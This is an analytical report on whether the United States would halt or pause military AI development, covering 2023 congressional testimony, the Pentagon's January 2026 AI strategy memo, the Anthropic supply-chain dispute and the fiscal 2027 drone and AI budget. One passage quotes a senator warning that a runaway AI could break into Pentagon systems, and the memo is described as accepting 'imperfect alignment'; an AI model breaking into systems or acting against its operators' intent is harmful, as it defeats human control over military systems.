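# Would the United States Halt Its Military AI Development? The Evidence from Defence Programmes

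## What a halt would mean, and how the US military gets its AI

When someone proposes stopping or slowing AI development, the usual reply is that the American military would never go along with it because its rivals would not. This exchange has changed little since March 2023, when an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause for six months. That May, John Sherman, then chief information officer of the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War), answered "No" to a pause, as Demarest reported in *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (2023).

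On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban "artificial superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development. The same day, Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, said at a news event that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

Stanley may well be right about what the Pentagon would do. But he rejected only a halt by the United States alone, and the companies that make the chatbots his office distributes across the military could stop training new ones without his approval. Whether the military "would never stop" depends a good deal on what stopping means, who would give the order and where the AI comes from.

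### Five outcomes

Military AI takes in every machine-learning system that armed forces build or buy, from office chatbots to target recognition and autonomous weapons. People who talk of stopping it may have any of these outcomes in mind:

1. A *total halt* is a deliberate stop to all development of military AI, with no end date.
2. A *pause* in training or adopting the most capable models is a deliberate stop for a set time, or until some stated condition holds. These models go by the name of frontier models, and private companies build almost all of them.
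3. A *ban on one class* removes a single kind of system and leaves the rest alone. The usual candidate is the autonomous weapon system, a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator.
4. *Conditions on use* let the military have a system but restrict what it may do with it, for instance by requiring a human to approve each strike.
5. A *slowdown* happens when money runs short, the technology fails or the paperwork takes years.

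A slowdown counts as restraint only if someone chooses it, but a stalled programme looks much the same from outside whatever stalled it. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told the Pentagon to finish its guidance on which parts of the department do what in AI. The Pentagon agreed, but the page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) still lists the recommendation as open, and in August 2026 officials expected to finish in April 2027. The Army rejected a proposal for AI targeting software on its planned XM-30 infantry vehicle. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) attributes the rejection to a licence fee of around $300,000 per vehicle per year and reports that the Army is looking for a cheaper option.

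Real proposals combine the outcomes. The Sanders–Casar bill would join a permanent ban on superintelligence to a pause on the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, mostly sets conditions. According to the summary in congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), it would keep AI away from nuclear launch and forbid autonomous lethal force without strict human oversight and a written waiver that the Secretary of Defense must sign personally. Alongside these limits, the bill endorses aggressive adoption of AI.

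### Alone or together, building or using

Restraint is unilateral when a state holds back regardless of what its rivals do, and mutual when each side holds back because the other does. Mutual restraint normally needs verification, a way for each side to check that the other is keeping to the limit. Someone who says "Unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" rejects only unilateral restraint and could still sign a treaty that limits both sides.

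The administration has shown little interest in treaties either. On 23 September, the heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down and urged governments to agree on global rules. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Rejecting international regulation does not logically rule out a narrower deal with Beijing. Sanders and Casar want both a unilateral pause at home and international agreements to stop superintelligence elsewhere.

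A state can also develop and test an autonomous weapon without deploying it, or deploy one that somebody else developed. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the Sanders–Casar bill covers developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing superintelligent systems. Including acquisition matters because the Pentagon buys its most capable models. In their own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar write that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy such systems, but they do not say whether that includes the Pentagon.

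Development and use are harder to separate for software than for missiles. GAO describes design, development, deployment and monitoring as phases that loop back into one another, and warns of "model drift", the loss of reliability over time. A military that stopped all development but kept its deployed systems would also have to stop retraining them. Some would slowly get worse, so a strict halt to development would eventually become a partial halt to use.

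### Who could give the order

The President could order a halt most directly. By late October 2026 the Marine Corps was carrying out an executive order requiring the whole executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that on 13 November the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which Stanley runs, became the Super Intelligence Office and its programmes continued as before. An order to stop work would pass through the same chain of command. Withholding the money would be harder, because under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 a president who does not want to spend what Congress has appropriated must ask Congress to cancel it.

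The Secretary of Defense works largely through memos and directives. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks created the CDAO by memo in December 2021, and a later memo can usually reverse an earlier one. Limits on AI that rest on memos are just as easy to undo. The Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI are an example: "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," GAO's Alissa Czyz says in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

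Hicks was acting under a law, though. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* traces the office to section 238 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019. Congress can use such a section to require activities or forbid them. In June 2026, Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed rewriting section 238 so that the Secretary "shall maintain" a set of AI activities under the CDAO. If that wording took effect, a Secretary who wanted a total halt would first need Congress to change the law.

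Congress can also pass prohibitions, and several members have proposed them in the Sanders–Casar bill, the Slotkin bill and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Gillibrand's bill went to the Armed Services Committee in June. The Sanders–Casar bill was still in committee in early November and is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

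Congress's other tool is its control of funding, which reaches the Pentagon in two ways. The base budget comes through yearly appropriations, and Congress can end a programme by removing its funding or barring the Pentagon from spending on it. Appropriations bills usually need 60 votes in the Senate, so a minority can block them. Reconciliation funding comes through a separate budget bill that needs only a simple majority. According to GAO, the 2025 reconciliation act provided about $1.7 billion for AI across the government. A programme that lost its base-budget funding could continue on reconciliation money until Congress passed another law to rescind that money.

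Courts act only when someone sues, and the one large case so far concerns a supplier. The Pentagon wanted Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 3 March 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which lets the Pentagon bar Anthropic's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. A federal court in California struck down the designation under one statute in August, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it under the other on 25 September, by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek,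 *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

The appeals judges resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Judges who defer this much to the government on a purchasing decision seem unlikely to order a weapons programme to stop.

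That leaves the supplier, which can refuse to sell, write conditions into the contract or stop training new models. Anthropic tried setting conditions and lost most of its business with the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says it wasn't hard to stop using the company's models, and the department still uses those of Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. Michael has an interest in saying so, and events in the summer of 2026 suggest the change was harder than he claims. In mid-July the Air Force told large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by 1 September, then within a month told them to disregard the instruction for now. Senior officials at the National Security Agency argued that without Anthropic's Mythos model it would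 be far harder for them to find and patch holes in the Pentagon's systems. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports both episodes.

Replacing one supplier while three others will sell is much easier than replacing all of them. Michael has taken two positions on the possibility of losing them all. In September he suggested that companies could voluntarily pause some work while they study the risks, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. In October he vowed to use export controls, among other tools, against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

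### Two supply routes

The Pentagon gets some of its AI roughly the way it gets aircraft, with an office deciding what it needs and paying a firm to build it. The Army, Navy and Air Force all do this, as does the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds earlier and riskier research. The deal may be an ordinary federal contract or an "other transaction agreement", which falls outside most procurement rules. Such agreements attract companies that rarely work for the government, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) sees a risk of less transparency and accountability.

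The Pentagon largely decides whether a system developed by this route exists. If it cancels the contract for a drone's targeting software, the firm may try to sell the software to allied armies, but there is no mass market to fund further work.

The other route is to rent AI that companies have already built for other customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. It usually buys such AI as a service, so the vendor keeps supplying and updating the model and the Pentagon never owns it. GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot platform, gives all personnel access to models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office. Stanley says up to 2 million people a week now use the platform, while perhaps 80,000 people in the whole department used AI before.

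A single system can also combine these routes. During Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System, a military data platform from the defence contractor Palantir (Kane and Chaudhry, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, 2026).

Because the Pentagon rents its frontier models from companies, a military halt is tied to a civilian one. If only the Pentagon stopped adopting new models, the companies would go on training them for other customers. The military could take up the latest one soon after changing its mind, so the halt would do little to reassure a rival. If the companies stopped and the Pentagon did not want to, it would keep the models it had and could adapt them to new jobs. To get better ones, it would have to become a frontier developer itself. Industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in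 2024, according to Stanford University figures cited by GAO, and corporate investment in AI that year passed $250 billion. The Pentagon's four agreements total at most $800 million.

The government has noticed this dependence, and argued in the Anthropic case that the company could manipulate its own software. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates to it. The same is true of almost any company that sells a model as a service.

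The Pentagon does not train frontier models, so the objection that "the Pentagon would never stop" only partly applies to a halt in their development. The objection is stronger against a ban on autonomous weapons. The military gets much of what goes into those weapons through contracts, and a good part of that work would continue if the AI companies paused.

### What the evidence can show

No president has ordered a halt to military AI, so all the evidence on the question is indirect. Official statements are the easiest evidence to find, but they also take the least effort to make. Stanley spoke hours before China's president, Xi Jinping, was due in the country, when a softer line might have looked like a concession. Michael called the military "quite conservative" in its use of AI for fighting wars, yet the Hindustan Times reports that planners had used an AI targeting system when preparing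 the February strike on Iran that hit a girls' school. A written order, such as the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, is stronger evidence than a remark because officials have to act on it, but a later order can withdraw it.

Spending is harder to fake than statements, but a budget request is only what the President asks for, and Congress may grant more, less or something else. A running programme proves that nobody has stopped it yet, but it doesn't prove that nobody would under a deal with China. A cancelled programme may simply have been too expensive, so its cancellation isn't necessarily evidence that the US would halt military AI.

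Auditors have more access, but it is still limited. For its October 2026 report, GAO surveyed officials on 10 of more than 300 projects and relied partly on what those officials chose to tell it. The total is uncertain. In April, GAO used a classified list of over 200 AI activities, and the difference could reflect growth or a different way of counting. Most federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI, but the Pentagon does not have to, and the early version of its inventory that GAO examined in 2022 left out classified work.

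Cases in which a supplier refused or paused show real behaviour under pressure, but there are few of them and most occurred under one administration. Outsiders know even less about China's programme. Models and war games can test the reasoning that "they won't, so we can't", but only under assumptions their designers chose. The history of weapons that the United States gave up shows what governments have done, but civilian companies were not selling most of those weapons by subscription, as they do with AI.

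None of this covers secret programmes. A single public project is enough to show that the United States has not halted, but the open record could not show a halt even if every known project closed, because secret ones might continue. A rival deciding whether to halt too would have to rely on its spies or on verification. Secrecy can also hide restraint. If the Pentagon has considered an AI weapon and quietly decided not to build it, there may be no contract, budget line or audit to find.

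## What officials have said and ordered since the 2023 call for a pause

An open letter in March 2023 led to the closest thing on record to a direct test of whether the American military would stop developing AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", but did not explain how anyone would verify it. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly.

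The institute addressed its call for a six-month pause to companies, and the Pentagon trains no models of this kind. Defence officials and senators still rejected the pause because of what China might do in the meantime, although it would have had little effect on the military at the time. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, told a Senate subcommittee that April that the armed forces could not use any of the leading language models on their secret networks, according to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Josh Lospinoso, head of the cybersecurity firm Shift5, said that American weapon systems were "simply not AI ready".

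### The case against a pause in 2023

Senator Mike Rounds, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, raised the letter at that hearing on 19 April. He thought pausing while rivals leapt ahead was riskier than continuing. He asked the witnesses whether anyone could expect other countries to pause, and what would happen if the United States slowed down while they did not. None of the three witnesses wanted a pause. Their answers contain three arguments that are easy to confuse, but each rules out something different.

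The most common objection to a pause was that rivals would continue. Lospinoso said so at the hearing, and John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, repeated it on 3 May. "If we stop, guess who is not going to stop?" he asked, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development*. Three weeks later he gave the flat "No" and, as Demarest reported, extended it to the intelligence agencies. Sherman's argument was against the United States pausing alone, whereas the letter had asked for a pause that included everyone who mattered. But the institute could not make Chinese laboratories comply, so an American official could reasonably expect the pause to end up one-sided.

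Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, thought it "close to impossible" to broker an international agreement to pause that governments could verify. Of the three arguments against the letter, only this one would still apply if every country promised to stop. It reflects the technology and diplomacy of 2023, however, and could go out of date. At the same hearing, Matheny asked the Pentagon to invest in controls built into AI chips that would prevent anyone from training large models without security safeguards. He also wanted companies to report their large training runs to the government. He proposed these measures to keep dangerous models away from rivals and criminals, but the ability to see and limit large training runs is also part of what a government would need to verify a pause.

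The last argument, about influence, was that the United States would give up its leadership on the ethics and norms of using AI if it stopped building it, as Lospinoso put it. Sankar pointed out that China requires generative models to display socialist characteristics, and he did not want such models to become the world's standard. This argument depends heavily on the first argument, because if Chinese developers stopped too, they would have no new models to set the standard. Sankar made a better point when he asked what would be different after "five months and 29 days". Matheny, too, said it was unclear how the country would use the time.

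Matheny also made the hearing's only argument for a pause. He worried most about new cyber and biological weapons, and thought their most likely source was a model stolen from the United States or built with American technology. He said the strongest reason to pause was to let American laboratories improve their security first. If he was right about theft, racing ahead would also supply China with American technology, which complicates the claim that only a pause helps China. Nobody pursued the point. The sound failed briefly, and the chairman, Senator Joe Manchin, moved on to data management.

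People who opposed a pause could still support rules. Manchin, then a Democrat, feared repeating the mistakes Congress had made with the internet and asked the witnesses to send him ideas for legislation within 30 to 60 days. Matheny wanted a licensing system, Sankar said he would welcome regulation, and Lospinoso thought it was "unfortunately" necessary. Senator Eric Schmitt, a Republican, said, "There is not going to be a pause," and that the only choice left was whether to lead.

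That autumn, Michèle Flournoy, who ran Pentagon policy under President Obama, made the stronger claim that stopping American AI progress is impossible. She argued in *AI Is Already at War* (Flournoy, 2023) that the mathematics is everywhere, the skills have spread widely, and both curiosity and profit drive the work. She added that trying to stop would be a mistake because China could use the opening to build a much more powerful military.

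The claim that a pause is impossible is too broad. It may hold for AI research in general, which anyone with a computer can do, but training frontier models takes large numbers of advanced chips. Since October 2022, the United States had been restricting China's access to those chips to slow it down. If withholding chips can slow China, a government could slow its own laboratories in much the same way. The Pentagon could also cancel its own projects no matter how widely the mathematics has spread. Flournoy herself says the Pentagon struggles to adopt AI because it lacks trained staff, testing facilities and flexible funding, so military AI was already moving more slowly than American AI as a whole.

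All of these people knew the subject well, and several had a stake in the answer. Palantir and Shift5 sell to the military. Flournoy discloses that she had advised Shield AI, which makes AI-piloted drones, and was advising Rhombus Power, whose software helps the military track nuclear missiles. Their interests don't make their arguments wrong, but two of the panel's three witnesses came from defence suppliers, so the panel was unlikely to include anyone who would argue for stopping.

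### The order of January 2026

Sherman said "No" at a conference, but on 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an order that took the same position much further. In *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a six-page memorandum to senior leaders and commanders, he ordered the whole department to become an "AI-first" fighting force.

The memo calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins", but it never argues that there is a race. The phrase "AI arms race" appears in a paragraph about software architecture, as a reason for program managers to buy systems with replaceable parts. The security commentator Jackie Singh objects in particular that the memo treats the race "as the weather", a settled condition that nobody has to defend (Singh, 2026, *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the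 Point*). The unclassified text does not name China either. A classified annex may name China and argue that there is a race, but officers who read only the public memo must take the race as given.

Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" are supposed to show the rest of the department how fast it can go:

1. *Swarm Forge* looks for new ways to fight with and against AI-enabled forces.
2. *Agent Network* develops AI agents for managing battles.
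3. *Ender's Foundry* builds simulations.
4. *Open Arsenal* turns technical intelligence into weapons.
5. *Project Grant* applies AI to deterrence.
6. *GenAI.mil* gives staff access to commercial models.
7. *Enterprise Agents* automates office work.

Each project has a single leader and reports its progress monthly, and each had six months to give users a first demonstration. Hegseth also gave every military department, combatant command and defence agency 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to run the same way.

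Another deadline makes the military depend more closely on AI companies. The CDAO must arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of their public release, and the Pentagon must treat this as a "primary procurement criterion". In April 2023 the armed forces had no leading model on their secret networks. If the CDAO meets this deadline and the companies then pause, the armed forces will run out of new models to install within about a month.

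To reduce internal delays, Hegseth's memo lets a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" waive any requirement or safeguard that Congress has not written into law. The memo lists testing, certification, contracting and security approvals among the possible "blockers". On its face, the waiver power covers the Pentagon's own directives, including its rules on autonomous weapons.

In the memo, Hegseth tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. The memo doesn't define the word, and Hegseth may have meant something looser, such as agreement between offices. If he meant it in the researchers' sense, he was telling commanders to field systems that might not do quite what their operators want. He tells the department which risk to prefer but doesn't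 estimate either one.

The incentives also discourage restraint. The Pentagon's cost-assessment office will review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. AI projects can lose funding too, but mainly when the figures for their use and their effect on missions are poor. The public text describes no danger that would justify stopping a project and gives no instructions for what the department should do if a rival agreed to limits.

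### What changed and what held

No administration since 2018 has treated stopping as an option. The Pentagon wrote its first AI strategy that year, during Trump's first term, and released it in 2019. According to Nextgov, the strategy called on the United States and its partners to adopt AI in order "to prevail on future battlefields". Under President Biden the department kept that goal, and Flournoy, a Democrat, wanted it to move faster. At the 2023 hearing, Rounds recalled the 2018 strategy as a prediction that AI would change the character of the battlefield. Hegseth similarly predicts in his memo that AI will "re-define the character of military affairs".

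The larger change is in how the Pentagon writes about caution. In February 2020, under Trump, it adopted ethical principles for AI. As Flournoy summarises them, staff were to use judgement and care, reduce unintended bias and build systems that people could understand and audit. Defence leaders also wanted operators to be able to switch off a system that misbehaved. The Biden administration's six tenets of 2021 grew out of these principles and encouraged real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies on global norms, according to KJZZ. In January 2023 the Pentagon updated its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. In the speech that May in which he refused a pause, Sherman also said the United States took pride in applying AI responsibly, unlike China and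 Russia. Officials usually argued for going faster while being careful, and they presented that care as an American advantage.

Hegseth's memo also redefines "Responsible AI", under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". A responsible model is now one without ideological "tuning" or supplier restrictions on lawful military uses. New contracts must permit "any lawful use", and the CDAO must bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo.

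Hegseth did not repeal the 2020 principles or the 2023 directive by name, and in October 2026 the GAO was still measuring projects against the 2021 tenets. So he has reduced the older rules' authority without removing them. Those rules governed how people built and used AI, so they were conditions on its use rather than limits on its development. The January memo weakens such conditions, which is a bigger change than anything in it about stopping development, because the Pentagon had no plan to stop.

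Sankar and Lospinoso argued in 2023 for continuing development partly so that democracies could set the norms. The 2026 memo also leaves out this argument. It does not mention norms for military AI, and it presents allies as valuable mainly for their access, capabilities, investments and insights. Because the conclusion is the same without the argument about norms, there is reason to doubt that it ever depended on that argument, and fear of falling behind seems to have been enough by itself.

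### September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and several of his competitors agreed. A reporter asked Trump the next day whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He said the government could put up some guardrails but named none.

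A day later Trump hardened his position. He wrote on Truth Social, the platform he owns, that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and he described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). The same day he telephoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and called the warnings "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. About a week later he floated an "AI Force". Graham (2026), in *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry*, quotes him promising to "cherish" the technology and watch over it while also looking for "BAD".

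His allies were less consistent about whether slowing down would be a disaster. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium on the grounds that China would overtake the United States. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending they needed permission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was also open to voluntary pauses. According to BOL News, however, he opposed regulating AI before release and preferred to enforce existing laws when products fail.

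Sacks and Johnson can't both be right about the stakes. If a slowdown would let China win the race, it would do so whether Congress ordered it or the companies chose it. Perhaps Sacks didn't expect the companies to act on their own warnings, and he suggested that they feared lawsuits as much as catastrophe. Or perhaps he thought a slowdown would do less harm than talk of a race implies. In either case, he objected to government compulsion. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on 29 September the White House published an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry, and that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

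Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that winning the AI race and staying ahead was probably among the country's most important tasks, and that it was a race the United States could not lose. Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, a Hungarian newspaper report, relays his remarks from Politico. It also quotes a reply from Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, who warned that a runaway AI could break into Pentagon systems as easily as any others. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, spoke of "unilateral disarmament" on 23 September. He conceded that any new technology carries risks but said, according to MeriTalk, that the American technology sector "is ahead" and would stay there. UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office* reports that by November, when the office took its new name, he was describing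 a move from experimental prototypes to "sovereign superintelligence" that would secure military superiority in every domain.

Officials of both parties have therefore given the same answer for more than three years, and the January memo adds deadlines. Agreement in Congress has weakened. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, and Senator Bernie Sanders already had a bill for one. But the people who would have to carry out a halt have shown no sign of wanting one.

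### The agreement nobody asked about

Nearly everyone who rejected a pause was rejecting one that the United States would make alone. In his second question, Rounds assumed that the rest of the world would carry on, and Sherman and Stanley answered on the same assumption. Reporters asked Trump about the American industry. Only Matheny directly addressed a pause that every side could verify. He said that governments could hardly arrange one, but he did not say that the United States should reject it.

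The statements are therefore weak evidence of whether the United States would stop if China did too. A government that would never stop would reject unilateral restraint in public, but so would one willing to stop together with China, because promising to stop first would weaken its bargaining position. Hegseth's January memo carries more weight than a remark, but he also wrote it with no agreement in place.

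Trump has come closest to ruling out a mutual halt as well. In November, at a summit of Pacific Rim leaders in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That sounds like a rejection of any treaty to halt development. But he also said "we have to be careful", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed during their talks in China that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that neither government included this in a written statement. If Bessent's account is accurate, Trump has accepted, at least in conversation, a shared limit on how armies use AI, though both countries could observe it and still develop every system they have planned.

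## What the budget shows

In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $102.5 billion for drones, AI and related technology, on top of the Pentagon's regular budget. Congress had approved none of it by early December. The request is good evidence that the administration does not plan to halt military AI development. Lawmakers have mostly argued about cost and the war with Iran, so the delay is much weaker evidence that Congress wants a halt.

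### Why nobody can give a total

The defence budget has no single line for military AI. The Pentagon mostly groups its spending by purpose, and machine learning is used in drones, command networks, intelligence software and office tools.

The closest figure to a total is the $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control that MeriTalk takes from the budget documents. It includes the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, part of an effort to connect commanders and weapons across the armed forces. The money pays for communications and ordinary software as well as AI.

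Drone spending has a similar problem. The Pentagon's total for "autonomous and remotely operated systems" covers both drones that pick out their own targets, which depend on AI, and drones that a soldier steers over a video link, which need little or none. Some totals also overlap. The request contains $20.6 billion for defending against drones and $53.6 billion for an initiative called Drone Dominance, but $14.4 billion is included in both figures, so adding them counts that money twice.

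### What the $102.5 billion would buy

Officials usually describe the whole request as $1.5 trillion, with $1.15 trillion from yearly appropriations and $350 billion from reconciliation. The Pentagon comptroller's own document, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), gives $1.45 trillion, with $1.1 trillion from yearly appropriations. The larger figure probably includes defence work outside the department, such as building nuclear warheads. Both versions have the same $350 billion, which the comptroller calls "mandatory" funding. About 29 per cent of it is for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy":

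| Budget item | Request ($ billion) | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| *Drone Dominance:* purchases | 16.9 | Uncrewed systems for air, sea and land |
| *Drone Dominance:* counter-drone | 14.4 | Defences for more than 250 sites |
| *Drone Dominance:* logistics | 13.5 | Leased sites, containers and transport |
| *Drone Dominance:* collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | Software that lets machines work together |
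| *Drone Dominance:* force generation | 4.3 | Staff, exercises and upkeep |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | 46.0 | Computing centres and equipment |
| AI-enabled deterrence | 2.4 | Classified |
| Pace-Setting Projects | 0.5 | Automation in cyber operations, intelligence, manufacturing and maintenance |
| **Total** | **102.5** | |

Only $4.5 billion of the Drone Dominance money is specifically for the software that would let drones operate together, a third of the amount for logistics. The drones may also contain AI, but the comptroller does not say how much of their cost is for AI.

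The Pace-Setting Projects get the most attention in the AI strategy, and Hegseth presented them in January as the model for the whole department, but they would receive less than 0.5 per cent of the $102.5 billion. The comptroller calls this "additional" money, so they presumably have other funding as well.

The $46 billion for infrastructure, which MeriTalk calls a "sovereign AI arsenal", would buy computing power. According to the Department of War, different parts of the military now buy their own clusters of graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models, and these clusters do not connect to one another. The department wants to replace them with a shared system that other government agencies could also use. The plan includes regional computing centres at home and abroad, some of them next to the military's regional commands, and smaller containerised units that troops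 could move. Despite the word "sovereign", part of the money would pay for facilities that contractors own and run.

This is the budget item that matters most if AI companies pause, because the military would need computing power to keep running and adapting the models it already had. The request is more than 57 times the combined ceiling of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four AI companies. The department mentions a "strategic training core", but does not say whether it would train new models there or only adjust existing ones. Building a frontier model would also take researchers and data, neither of which is in the comptroller's description. Under the plan, the Pentagon would depend less on the companies' computers, but perhaps just as much on their models.

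### From $226 million to $54.6 billion

The largest increase is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which took over the Replicator drone initiative. DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, about 242 times as much. That appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

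Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* reports that only $1 billion of the DAWG request is in the base budget. The other $53.6 billion, or 98 per cent, depends on reconciliation. If Congress granted only the base request, DAWG's budget would grow about 4.4-fold instead of 242-fold.

News reports give several figures for what is largely the same money. The $53.6 billion is the Drone Dominance item in the table, and adding the $1 billion from the base budget makes $54.6 billion. In October Hegseth asked for "roughly $50 billion" for autonomous and robotic systems, which MeriTalk describes as part of the $350 billion reconciliation request. ExecutiveGov places Hegseth's $50 billion outside the fiscal 2027 request, which conflicts with the comptroller's document. He was almost certainly rounding down the $53.6 billion, so adding the two figures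 would count the same money twice.

The factor of 242 also makes the planned growth in drone spending look faster than it is, because DAWG started small and other parts of the military were already buying drones. Requests for the whole department are a better measure. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. The matching figures for 2027 appear to be the $54 billion and $20.6 billion that MeriTalk found in the budget documents. If so, the total would rise from $16.5 billion to $74.6 billion, about four and a half times as much.

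Jules Hurst, who is acting as the Pentagon's comptroller, gave a different breakdown of the same $74.6 billion. He told reporters that the department wanted $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and logistics, and another $21 billion for counter-drone technology, munitions and advanced systems such as uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighter jets. If that $21 billion does not depend on reconciliation, the Pentagon would still be seeking more for 2027 than it sought for 2026, even without the Drone Dominance money. Two years of requests are too few to show a long-term trend, although DefenseScoop describes the 2026 request as itself a major increase.

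Hurst said the department chose reconciliation partly because it has more freedom over when to spend money provided that way. He also thought the method suited one-time increases and technology that changes quickly. Republicans had used it a year earlier to add about $150 billion for defence without needing Democratic votes, so the plan was less reckless than it looks in hindsight. But under the plan, most of the autonomy money depended on a bill Congress did not have to pass.

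The Pentagon's budget labels complicate any proposal to stop developing military AI while still allowing its use. The Pentagon classes the whole DAWG request as research and development, even though the plan includes buying large numbers of drones. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helps prepare the budget, defended this by saying that the office would keep buying small batches and changing them. If Congress cut off research and development money for DAWG, it would also stop the office from buying finished drones.

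### What Congress has decided

House Republicans proposed $60 billion for defence in their July reconciliation plan, about 17 per cent of what the administration wanted. *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the House then voted, by a margin of two, to adopt the $95 billion budget resolution containing that sum. The resolution started the reconciliation process but provided no money. MeriTalk reports that the $60 billion was largely for replacing munitions and paying for current conflicts, so little of it might have gone to drones or AI even if it had become law.

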